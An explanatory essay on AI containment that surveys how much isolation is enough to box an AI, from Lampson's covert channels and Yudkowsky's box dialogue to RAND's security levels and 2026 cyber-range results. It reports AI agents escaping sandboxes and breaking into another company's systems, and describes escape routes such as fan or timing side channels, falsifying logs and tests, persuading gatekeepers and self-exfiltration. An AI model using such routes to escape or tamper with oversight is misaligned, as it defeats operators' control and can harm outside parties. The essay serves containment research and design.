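# How much isolation is enough to contain an AI

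## What it means to contain an AI, and what "adequate" can mean

AI containment is the practice of running an AI so that it can affect the world only through routes its operators have chosen. Many writers call it boxing and some call it confinement. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the three words interchangeably. People contain an AI when they want to use or test it but do not trust it, because it may have undiscovered faults or may work against them. Writers on AI risk were already arguing in 2002 about how strong this isolation would have to be. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments that their developers had thought were closed.

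For example, a language model might run on one computer in a locked office. An operator types questions, reads the answers on a text screen, and decides what to do with them. The box consists of the computer and its software, the office door, the operator, and the rules the operator follows. Part of the software is a sandbox, which limits what the model can read, change and connect to. The computer has no network connection, which engineers call an air gap. The operator is a gatekeeper, a person who talks to the AI and can release it or act on its answers.

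A channel is any route, intended or not, by which information or influence passes into or out of the box. The keyboard and screen are intended channels, but the computer also gives off heat, draws current and makes noise, all of which vary with the work it is doing. Unintended channels that are by-products of computing are called side channels. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that could control a processor's cooling fan and use it to send hidden signals in Morse code. Such a signal does harm only if something picks it up, such as a phone on the desk.

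A box can also fail without anything crossing the office wall. Babcock and colleagues want barriers that stop an AI from falsifying its tests, tampering with the monitoring, hiding dormant copies of itself in a device's firmware, and hacking other computers over the internet. An air gap protects against only the last of these. In the office, the model might alter the log that the operator reads each evening, and the operator might then release the model on false evidence.

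### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security had a version of this problem decades earlier. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a tax return. He assumed that the system already stopped the program from reading anything else. The program could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. The customer can point to wrong outputs as evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program. He had more hope of preventing leaks, and he called that task the confinement problem.

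Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with simple ones. The program can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file that the owner can open, or send a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. Other leaks are harder to spot. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a program can signal a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and a second program can read the bit by trying to open that file. In the last leak on the list, the program switches between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine detects the change in the system's performance. That signal is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code can make it reliable however small the effect, provided it is not zero, though the data rate will be low. He called routes like this one, which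 nobody designed to carry information, covert channels.

Lampson's rule of "total isolation" would block every leak on the list by barring a confined program from keeping memory between runs and from calling any other program. He judged the rule quite impractical, because a program can do very little without the operating system, and some of the leaks run through the operating system. His alternative lets a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. The customer, not the program, determines what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary.

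The alternative depends on a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could produce one for even a moderately complex system. He also expected enforcement to take substantial resources, and noted that a customer who can accept some leakage could use fewer by capping the capacity of the covert channels. Steven Lipner replied to him in 1975. According to a Purdue University lecture, Lipner concluded that closing the storage and billing routes reduces efficiency only a little, while closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

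### From leaky programs to boxed AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published a short dialogue in 2002 in which one speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other speaker grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but objects that a smarter one would persuade someone to release it: "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky tested the objection by playing the AI against human gatekeepers, and called the results anecdotal. A leak in Lampson's problem needs an outside accomplice who knows the code and waits for the signal, but a boxed AI without an accomplice might recruit the person at the screen. The stakes also differ, since Lampson's customer can lose only the data he put in. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, splits boxing into two challenges, keeping the AI from interacting with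 the world and keeping it from convincing its keepers to let it out.

About a decade after the dialogue, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar arrangement in *Thinking inside the box*, which they called Oracle AI, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes the Oracle as having no physical manipulators and communicating only by text, much like the model in the office. In the same period, Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to keep a superintelligence from leaking out of its enclosure. (A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.) Yampolskiy defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", a name that echoes Lampson's, and proposed a protocol that might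 delay the harm while people drew some benefit from the machine.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy then brought the subject back to computer security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and in their guidelines a year later. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that performs about as well as a person at most cognitive tasks. The guidelines call for an explicit threat model and for defence in depth, which means using several dissimilar barriers so that a flaw in one does not release the AI. In 2017 the three reported encouraging progress on the human side of the problem, but essentially no work on stopping an AGI from hacking its way to the internet.

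### Thieves and aims

Most computer security keeps intruders out and trusts the people who have been given access. Containment restricts an untrusted model that already has legitimate access to a processor and to the operator's attention. A laboratory may well also fear that someone will steal its model, and some measures serve both purposes. An air gap, for example, hinders both a remote thief and a model that is trying to reach the internet. Other measures serve only one. Encrypting the disk protects the model from a burglar who carries the computer away, but it doesn't contain the model while it is running, because the machine has to decrypt the model to run it. A rule that the operator must never execute code written by the model helps contain the model but doesn't prevent theft.

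Containing an AI also differs from giving it good aims. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* sorts methods of control by whether they limit what the AI can do, shape what it wants, or catch it when it misbehaves. Boxing is a method of the first kind. Babcock and colleagues do not think it is a long-term solution. They hope for systems that learn what humans value and that help, or at least do not resist, the people who correct their faults. A system with both properties would not need a box. But developers are very unlikely to get those properties right on the first attempt, so they need a box in which to run the attempts that go wrong.

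Armstrong gives another reason to work on boxes. He argues that a safe Oracle is much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, though he warns against taking his estimate of the gap too literally. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to give it their own values, but they would all accept the same description of a safe Oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. His argument is convincing about staying in the box but weaker about the answers, since he concedes that an Oracle could steer people through what it tells them. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an encyclopedia-style article, identifies the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that carries important information but cannot be used to manipulate the operators. It also counts designing an AI with no incentive to leave as part of boxing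 theory, so not everyone distinguishes between boxing an AI and shaping its aims in the same way.

### Four senses of "adequate"

Armstrong writes that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is in a box. A page later he defends boxing, arguing that imperfect precautions are useful. The two statements are compatible because he judges the box by a different standard in each. Writers use at least four such standards and seldom say which one they mean.

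**Absolute adequacy** means that no escape is possible, whatever is in the box. Lampson aimed at something like this for data. He wanted to confine any program so that it could not leak. A designer who claims as much for an AI needs a complete list of channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could compile, and a proof that each one is closed. Babcock and colleagues repeat the common view that perfect security is impossible, and add that it is important to get very close against a superhuman opponent. "Very close" is no longer an absolute standard, and applying it requires a way to measure how close a design is.

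**Attacker-relative adequacy** means that no attacker with a stated level of ability can escape. That level is the assumed capability, or how good the designer supposes the AI to be at hacking, persuasion and planning. Yudkowsky's second speaker uses this standard when conceding that sealed hardware might hold an AI less intelligent than a human. Babcock and colleagues also use it when they discuss sandboxes. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major virtualisation or sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They thought it was probably feasible to find and fix all the flaws that a human could find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired products to withstand anything smarter. A system can meet this standard and still let the AI escape if the AI is more capable than the designer supposed. *The AGI Containment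 Problem* starts from this uncertainty about the capabilities and motivations of systems that nobody has yet built.

**Risk-based adequacy** is closest to ordinary security practice. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines adequate security as security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm" from the loss or misuse of information or from unauthorised access to it. For containment, the harm that counts is whatever the AI does once it is out. One can then write the standard as an inequality:

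*p* × *H* ≤ *T*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI escapes during a stated period, *H* is the harm if it does, and *T* is the largest expected harm that the people responsible will tolerate. We can calculate *p* by multiplying the chance that the AI tries to escape by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Good aims make the AI less likely to try, and strong isolation makes an attempt less likely to succeed.

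The chance of escape, *p*, grows with the length of the period. If it is 1 in 10,000 each day, independently of other days, it reaches about 9.5% over 1,000 days. *p* can also be as large as the sum of the chances for each channel, including the unknown chances for channels nobody has listed. The permitted *p* shrinks as *H* grows. Suppose an escape would kill all eight billion people alive, and the tolerated expected loss is one life. Then *p* must not exceed about 1 in 8 billion, which no feasible number of test runs could confirm. For harms of that size, the risk-based standard is nearly as demanding as the absolute one.

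**Comparative adequacy** means that running the AI in a given box is better than the available alternatives. The abstract of Armstrong's paper makes this claim in calling Oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". Turchin (2021) reports that confinement is considered a low-quality solution, but argues that it can still stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. Yampolskiy thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely and offers his protocol to give researchers a little more time. These positions are all compatible with the view of the writer Vernor Vinge, whom Babcock and colleagues quote, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run.

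The comparative standard is the easiest to meet and the easiest to abuse, because the result depends on who lists the alternatives. If the list leaves out the option of not running the AI, almost any box will pass. A box can also make things worse if operators trust a weak one and run a system they would otherwise have left switched off.

### One box, four verdicts

Suppose the designer of the office box assumes the model hacks about as well as a competent professional and persuades about as well as an ordinary salesperson. Suppose also that the sandbox, the air gap and a trained operator contain such a model. The figures below are invented for illustration.

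The box fails the absolute standard because the operator reads the screen and can act on what it shows. Removing the screen would make the computer unusable, and the fan and heat could still carry signals out. The box passes the attacker-relative standard because the designer has assumed a model that the box can hold.

The risk-based verdict depends on how sure the designer is of that assumption. Suppose the designer is 99% sure, and in the remaining 1% of cases the model is far more capable than it looked and has a 50% chance of escaping within a year. Then *p* is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If an escaped model could do $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $50,000, and a company that tolerates $1 million of expected harm can accept the box. With $10 billion of possible damage, the expected harm rises to $50 million and the company can't accept the same box. The designer would have to bring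 *p* down to 1 in 10,000, either with much better evidence about the model's ability or with barriers that hold even against the more capable model.

Whether the box is adequate in the comparative sense depends on what else the company might do. If it would otherwise give the model an internet connection and an email account, the box is adequate even at $10 billion. Compared with leaving the computer switched off, the box is more dangerous at either figure, and only the value of the model's answers could justify using it.

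## How capable an AI to design for, and the scales of isolation

A designer might promise that an AI has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its box in a year. Nobody can check that promise until someone specifies how capable the AI is, because a box that contains one model can fail to contain its successor.

One example is the virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a physical one, which people often use to run programs they don't trust. In 2023 AI models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An ordinary virtual machine could probably have contained such a model easily. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* publicised a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an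 OpenAI model, running as an agent, meaning it could use tools and take many steps by itself. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Virtual machines had presumably improved since 2023, but much less than the models had.

A reader's comment under the post quotes another result, in which the tester ran the agent against Firecracker, a virtual machine built to expose as little code as possible to attack. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. A designer therefore has to specify how long the AI may try to escape, as well as the AI and the virtual machine.

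### Tests that may be unsafe to run

Testing is the main way to learn what an AI can do and what it is trying to do. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy explain that this can be circular, because a test that would show whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. If the AI can already find new security flaws, the test gives it an opportunity to use them.

They illustrate this with an AI trained only to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code in the game and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field can hold. Some training software copies the score into a wider field before showing it to the AI, so an AI that broke out of the game and into the computer running it could get a much higher score. By then it would have escaped from two environments, raising its score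 enormously each time, and would be running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and many other games of *Mario* with low scores.

The three researchers think that many kinds of goals, though not all, would give an AI a reason to interfere with its own test. An AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect, and taking control of the test environment is one way to pass. They also think the first AI with human-level general intelligence may surprise its makers, because it may come from a design meant for narrower tasks and run without suitable precautions. They conclude that a box for testing has to stay secure even if the AI is significantly more intelligent than its designers expected.

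Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an evaluation to estimate the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped and broke into another company's systems. Rafe Pilling, of the security firm Sophos, told IT Brew that the sandbox was "insufficient for the model". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026, it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

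The argument does not settle how large the safety margin should be. If the box must hold any AI, however capable, the designer must again meet the absolute standard. In practice, developers usually have some information about a new model, because they can test its predecessors and early versions first and begin with tests that give the model few tools. The box then needs only enough margin for one step of progress, provided the steps are small, but AISI's 2026 results make it hard to assume they will be.

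### What testers measured in 2026

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research.

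| Results published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

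AISI noted that the ranges in the May results were small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Even two versions of one model can differ enough to change a designer's assumptions.

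Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI spent five months preparing it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved the range the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. AISI's forecasters test frontier models for a living and had built the range themselves, so their error is good evidence for a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded, which shows how little warning the previous model's results can give.

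Solving the range was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model's ability also depends on how much computing its operators pay for. When AISI tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the model's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the largest budget AISI tried. A designer who assumes a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview therefore also has to specify how many tokens it can use.

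The Zero Energy result has several limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and more computing power, better tools or a human guide might improve it. This lower bound matters more than the limits when choosing what capability to assume, because a designer needs to know what the model might do at its best. The disabled safeguards are also less of an objection here than for a public product,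 since developers often switch safeguards off in the tests that need containment.

A cyber range is still an imperfect guide to whether a box will hold a model. It tests whether the model can take over a network, whereas a contained model has to get out of its own environment first. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July. The unreleased model helped it, and the sandbox was a different target, but its failures on the range clearly didn't mean that a sandbox would hold it. Designers therefore have good reason to assume more capability when a model succeeds on a hard range, but little reason to assume less when it fails.

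A box may also have to hold models developed after it was designed. AISI estimates a "time horizon" for cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, measured in human experts' time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Over a year, the time horizon would grow about 2.8 times if it doubled every eight months and about 5.9 times if it doubled every 4.7 months. A designer who planned a year ahead using the November estimate would have allowed for less than half the growth implied by the February one.

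AISI's test suite can also no longer measure the upper limit of the best models' abilities, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks. The problem extends beyond the leading laboratories. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the best models' latest jumps in ability.

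### Light, medium and heavy containment

After assuming how capable the AI will be, a designer needs a way to describe how strong its containment is. *The AGI Containment Problem* grades containment by how much it burdens the developers. Light containment is about as burdensome as developing and using a software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. Keeping an off switch within reach adds almost no burden, while restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment, because it makes the AI much less useful and much harder to study.

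Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy focused on cost because they worried that developers would not use expensive boxes, and earlier proposals seemed too burdensome for competitive projects. They thought that the research of 2016 needed nothing beyond light containment and that developers were unlikely to adopt more. For an AI that had shown it could improve itself, they thought light containment would probably not be enough. They called the heavy proposals a "gold standard" and wanted more work on them. They also knew of no research on which affordable measures work best.

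The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* predict that developers will run all their experiments on networked computers so that they can get work done. OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 fitted this prediction, as it had limited network access so that the models could install software. In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that companies isolate their test models more aggressively. Ji said this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, instead of working through the cloud. For a company that runs many evaluations, that would be at least medium containment and possibly heavy.

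A measure's burden is a poor guide to its strength, though. An air gap is burdensome, but it doesn't protect the test data from the AI. The burden also depends on the work. Limiting an AI to "yes" or "no" would hardly bother a team that only wants to know whether a proof is correct, but it would ruin the work of a team building a conversational assistant. Better tools can also reduce the burden without changing what a measure can stop. The slides reserve heavy containment for cases that require a provable guarantee, so the researchers evidently expected burden and strength to rise together. They may often do so, but a designer still can't tell from the word "heavy" which AI the box can hold.

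### RAND's five security levels

The other scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The scale grades security by the attacker it should stop. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which encode its abilities. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

The researchers drew on interviews with about 30 experts and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribing staff and military takeover. They divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skills. With the experts' help, they then scored how feasible each kind of theft was for each class, on a scale of 1 to 5. They assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the theft it guards against. They adjusted the results in further rounds of discussion,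 so the levels depend more on expert judgement than on a formula.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
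| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5 is weaker than the others because it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops such operations. RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states.

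These levels are useful for frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks typically use "if-then" rules, so that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain protections. RAND observed that frameworks at the time often specified which attackers the security should stop but had no concrete plans for stopping them. It offered its levels as a rough blueprint. For instance, a company can require SL3 at one capability threshold and SL4 at a higher one, which gives outsiders a list of measures to check.

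The "if" half of such a rule needs as much care as the "then" half. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that hasn't defined its risk tolerance, which is *T* in the risk-based standard, can choose a security level but can't show that it is high enough. RAND notes that its levels do not determine how much security anyone needs.

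### When the thief is the model

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Its scale covers attacks by outsiders and, from SL3 upwards, by insiders with legitimate access, such as disgruntled employees. But a contained AI can do a lot of harm without moving its weights.

Limiting the output rate is an excellent defence against a thief stealing a model's weights, or a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, but it does not stop a model from sending a persuasive letter or a short command to another computer. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. If the only link out of the building carries one megabit per second, copying out even one terabyte would take about 93 days, which gives the guards plenty of time to notice. A 500-character message would take four thousandths of a second.

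Several later documents come closer to treating the AI as the attacker. The most direct is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that took up RAND's highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) design mainly against states, whose top operations they compare to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But they also name misaligned or compromised AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as a distinct form of insider threat. They believe the defences against states and against such models overlap substantially. The March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they expect later versions will probably address it more directly.

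The draft's architecture would also hinder a model that wanted to copy itself. It puts the whole development network behind an air gap and keeps the weights in inner enclaves, which run only approved code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Sabotage is harder to prevent, because a model can do research badly without sending anything out. Lampson thought only certification of the program could prevent this kind of failure. The draft's personnel measures don't transfer well either. They include interviews with an employee's references and obligations that continue after the employee leaves, which don't apply to a model.

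Other recent work covers related threats. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale, also based on the adversary's capacity, to research secrets. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI will help less well-resourced attackers, but there the AI is the thief's tool. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* is more relevant to containment. It argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency could leak information or commit sabotage as a human insider can, and that existing insider-risk policies have not yet adapted.

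The frameworks show the same gap. Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean security controls against a model being stolen or copying itself out (self-exfiltration). Containment is broader than that, because a model could stay where it is and attack other people's computers over a permitted connection. They also found that the companies' plans for a loss of control over an AI were "vastly underdeveloped" and mostly described open research problems.

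Matching an AI to one of RAND's classes of attacker works badly because those classes combine hacking skill with money, spies and physical access. A model might program as well as a state's best programmers but have no way to open a door. It also starts inside the system, past some of the barriers that would stop an outside thief.

### Why isolation is not one dial

Both scales suggest that designers can arrange boxes in a line from weak to strong. They can do this for a single channel. With several channels, box A is at least as strict as box B only if it is at least as strict on every one of them. If *s*ₐ(*c*) is the ability that an AI needs to get through channel *c* in box A, and *s*ᵦ(*c*) is the same for box B, the condition is:

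*s*ₐ(*c*) ≥ *s*ᵦ(*c*) for every channel *c*

Box A is strictly stronger than box B if it does at least as well on every channel and better on at least one. In many pairs, each box does better than the other on some channel, so neither is stronger overall.

This example compares two setups using invented ability scores out of 10. An AI can escape from the office computer, which has an air gap and a talkative operator, with a hacking ability of at least 9 to get out over a network or a persuasive ability of at least 3 to win over the operator. The second setup is a virtual machine on a networked server, where a program marks the model's answers and nobody reads what it writes. An AI can escape from it with a hacking ability of at least 4 or a persuasive ability of at least 9.

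| AI in the box | Office computer | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking 6, persuasion 2 | Holds | Fails |
| Hacking 3, persuasion 5 | Fails | Holds |
| Hacking 6, persuasion 5 | Fails | Fails |

An AI trying to escape will use whichever channel is easiest for it, so averaging the figures (6 for the office, 6.5 for the server) is meaningless. Comparing the weakest channels, 3 for the office and 4 for the server, also favours the server. That comparison is sound if the AI is equally good at everything, but it gives the wrong answer for the AI in the first row.

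RAND makes the same point about theft. Extra investment against one category of attack "does not compensate" for gaps in another, and guarding one copy of the weights well does not prevent theft if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. RAND can still number its levels from SL1 to SL5 because each level includes every measure in the levels below it, so a higher level is at least as strict on everything. Companies don't necessarily add measures in that order. A company with the guards and locks of SL5 but the software security of SL2 has reached only SL2, though it may have spent far more than another company at that level.

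Boxes that don't follow such a path can seldom be ranked by strictness. RAND sorts its attacks into nine categories. If two boxes were given random ratings from 1 to 5 in each category, one would be at least as strict as the other in all nine only about 2% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because actual ratings aren't random and a company that is careful about one thing tends to be careful about most others. Even so, two designs from different teams probably won't have a clear ranking.

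Tightening one channel can also loosen another. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers behind an air gap may create unintended connections to work around technical problems. The box in use is then less strict than its design. Any comparison between boxes also covers only the channels that somebody has listed. The safest comparison is between a box and the same box with one measure added, after checking that the operators have not changed their habits to get around the new measure.

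An assumed capability therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of skill. The cyber ranges help set the figure for hacking, but they provide none for persuasion. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that above some level of intelligence nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that above a higher level even its log files need great care. It doesn't specify either level.

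## Why extreme isolation is used as a test case

Real boxes are hard to rank by strictness, so writers on containment can instead imagine one that is stricter than all of them on every channel, such as a sealed room or an encrypted computer. Some argue that an AI that could escape this extreme box could escape any ordinary one. Others grant that the extreme box might hold, but argue that nothing useful would come out of it. A few assume that containment is perfect to see which problems remain.

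### From a strict box to a laxer one

The argument from escape compares boxes channel by channel. Again, *s*ₐ(*c*) and *s*ᵦ(*c*) are the abilities an AI needs to get through channel *c* in boxes A and B, and *a*(*c*) is the ability it actually has. It can escape from a box if it has enough ability for at least one channel. Suppose box A is at least as strict as box B on every channel, and the AI can escape from box A through channel *c*. Then:

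*a*(*c*) ≥ *s*ₐ(*c*) ≥ *s*ᵦ(*c*)

The same AI can therefore escape from box B through the same channel. But an AI that can escape from box B may not be able to escape from box A. If escaping from box A requires a hacking ability of 8 and escaping from box B requires 4, an AI with an ability of 6 can escape only from box B.

| What we know about one AI | What follows |
|---|---|
| It can escape from the stricter box | It can escape from the laxer box |
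| The laxer box holds it | The stricter box holds it too |
| The stricter box holds it | Nothing about the laxer box |
| It can escape from the laxer box | Nothing about the stricter box |

If we conclude from a thought experiment that a vault on the Moon would hold a certain AI, we still do not know whether an office with an internet connection would. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 also does not show that the same models could have crossed an air gap.

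The argument also requires the extreme box to be stricter than the real system on every channel. If an AI escapes an imagined vault by persuading a guard it can talk to, we can't infer from that whether it could escape a server where nobody reads what it writes.

People usually pair the strictest isolation with the most capable AI. If a superintelligence could escape from a vault, it could also escape from an office, but this doesn't show that a weaker AI could escape. A 2026 model might be unable to escape from either. The premise that a superintelligence could escape from the vault also needs support, since nobody has a superintelligence to test.

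### When a safe box is useless

The argument from uselessness has a gap that is easier to miss. Tightening a box usually makes it less useful, so a box may be useless only because it is tighter than it needs to be. A computer that nobody may switch on is perfectly contained and perfectly useless, but this is no objection to boxing. To show that boxing cannot be the main plan for dealing with dangerous AI, one needs something like this:

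1. Every box looser than box X is unsafe.
2. Neither box X nor any stricter box can produce an output that achieves the goal.
3. Therefore, no box is both safe and able to achieve the goal.

Boxes can't all be ranked from loose to strict, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless the argument also covers designs that are looser than X in one respect and stricter in another. The conclusion also depends on the goal, since a boxed AI that can't save the world might still earn its owner a profit.

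### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, argues for both premises. Alice proposes an AI that sounds safe, Bob objects, and Alice adds a restriction. The second half is rough notes, so some objections are only a few words long.

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. People can ask it anything, but it cannot act directly. Bob replies that this restriction relies on the AI's goals, which may include something besides answering if its builders get them wrong. He also thinks people give up a great deal by restricting it. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) might stop anyone else from creating a dangerous superintelligence, which Bob calls a pivotal achievement. He would not accept losing that if the question-answering AI were only 0.01% safer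 than the one that acts, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for sending answers. The AI now has no way to act physically even if its goals are wrong, and its answers are as useful as before. Bob points out that the AI might learn to control the currents in the transistors, which affect the radio waves. Alice therefore runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware or the simulations. It would be very hard for the AI to work out how its actions affected the radio signal, but people could still read its full answers to any question.

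Bob next objects that the AI can manipulate the people who read its answers, so Alice decides not to tell the AI about humans. This is the first restriction that makes the answers much less useful. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that an AI without information about the world could be a very good theorem prover but could not translate a book into Finnish to a native speaker's satisfaction. The restriction also may not work, since Bob thinks the AI could deduce a lot from its own code.

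Alice next limits each answer to a few bits, which leaves no room for a persuasive letter. Bob notices that the AI could still send a signal by choosing when to reply, so Alice makes it reply at fixed times. Bob asks what anyone could do with so little information. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI.

A one-bit answer could be extremely valuable, but a wrong one could be just as harmful. An AI with bad goals could recommend whichever policy made a later hostile AI more likely, and Alice and Bob would have no way to check the recommendation. Alice doubts that the AI could coordinate with one that doesn't exist yet. Bob insists that it could, because two AIs that can predict each other's reasoning may cooperate without exchanging a message.

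Alice's last proposal does not require anyone to trust the AI. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. A program called a verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Nobody reads the proof, so the AI cannot hide a message in it, and it cannot get a 1 for an invalid proof unless the verifier has a bug. Bob agrees that the system might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless."

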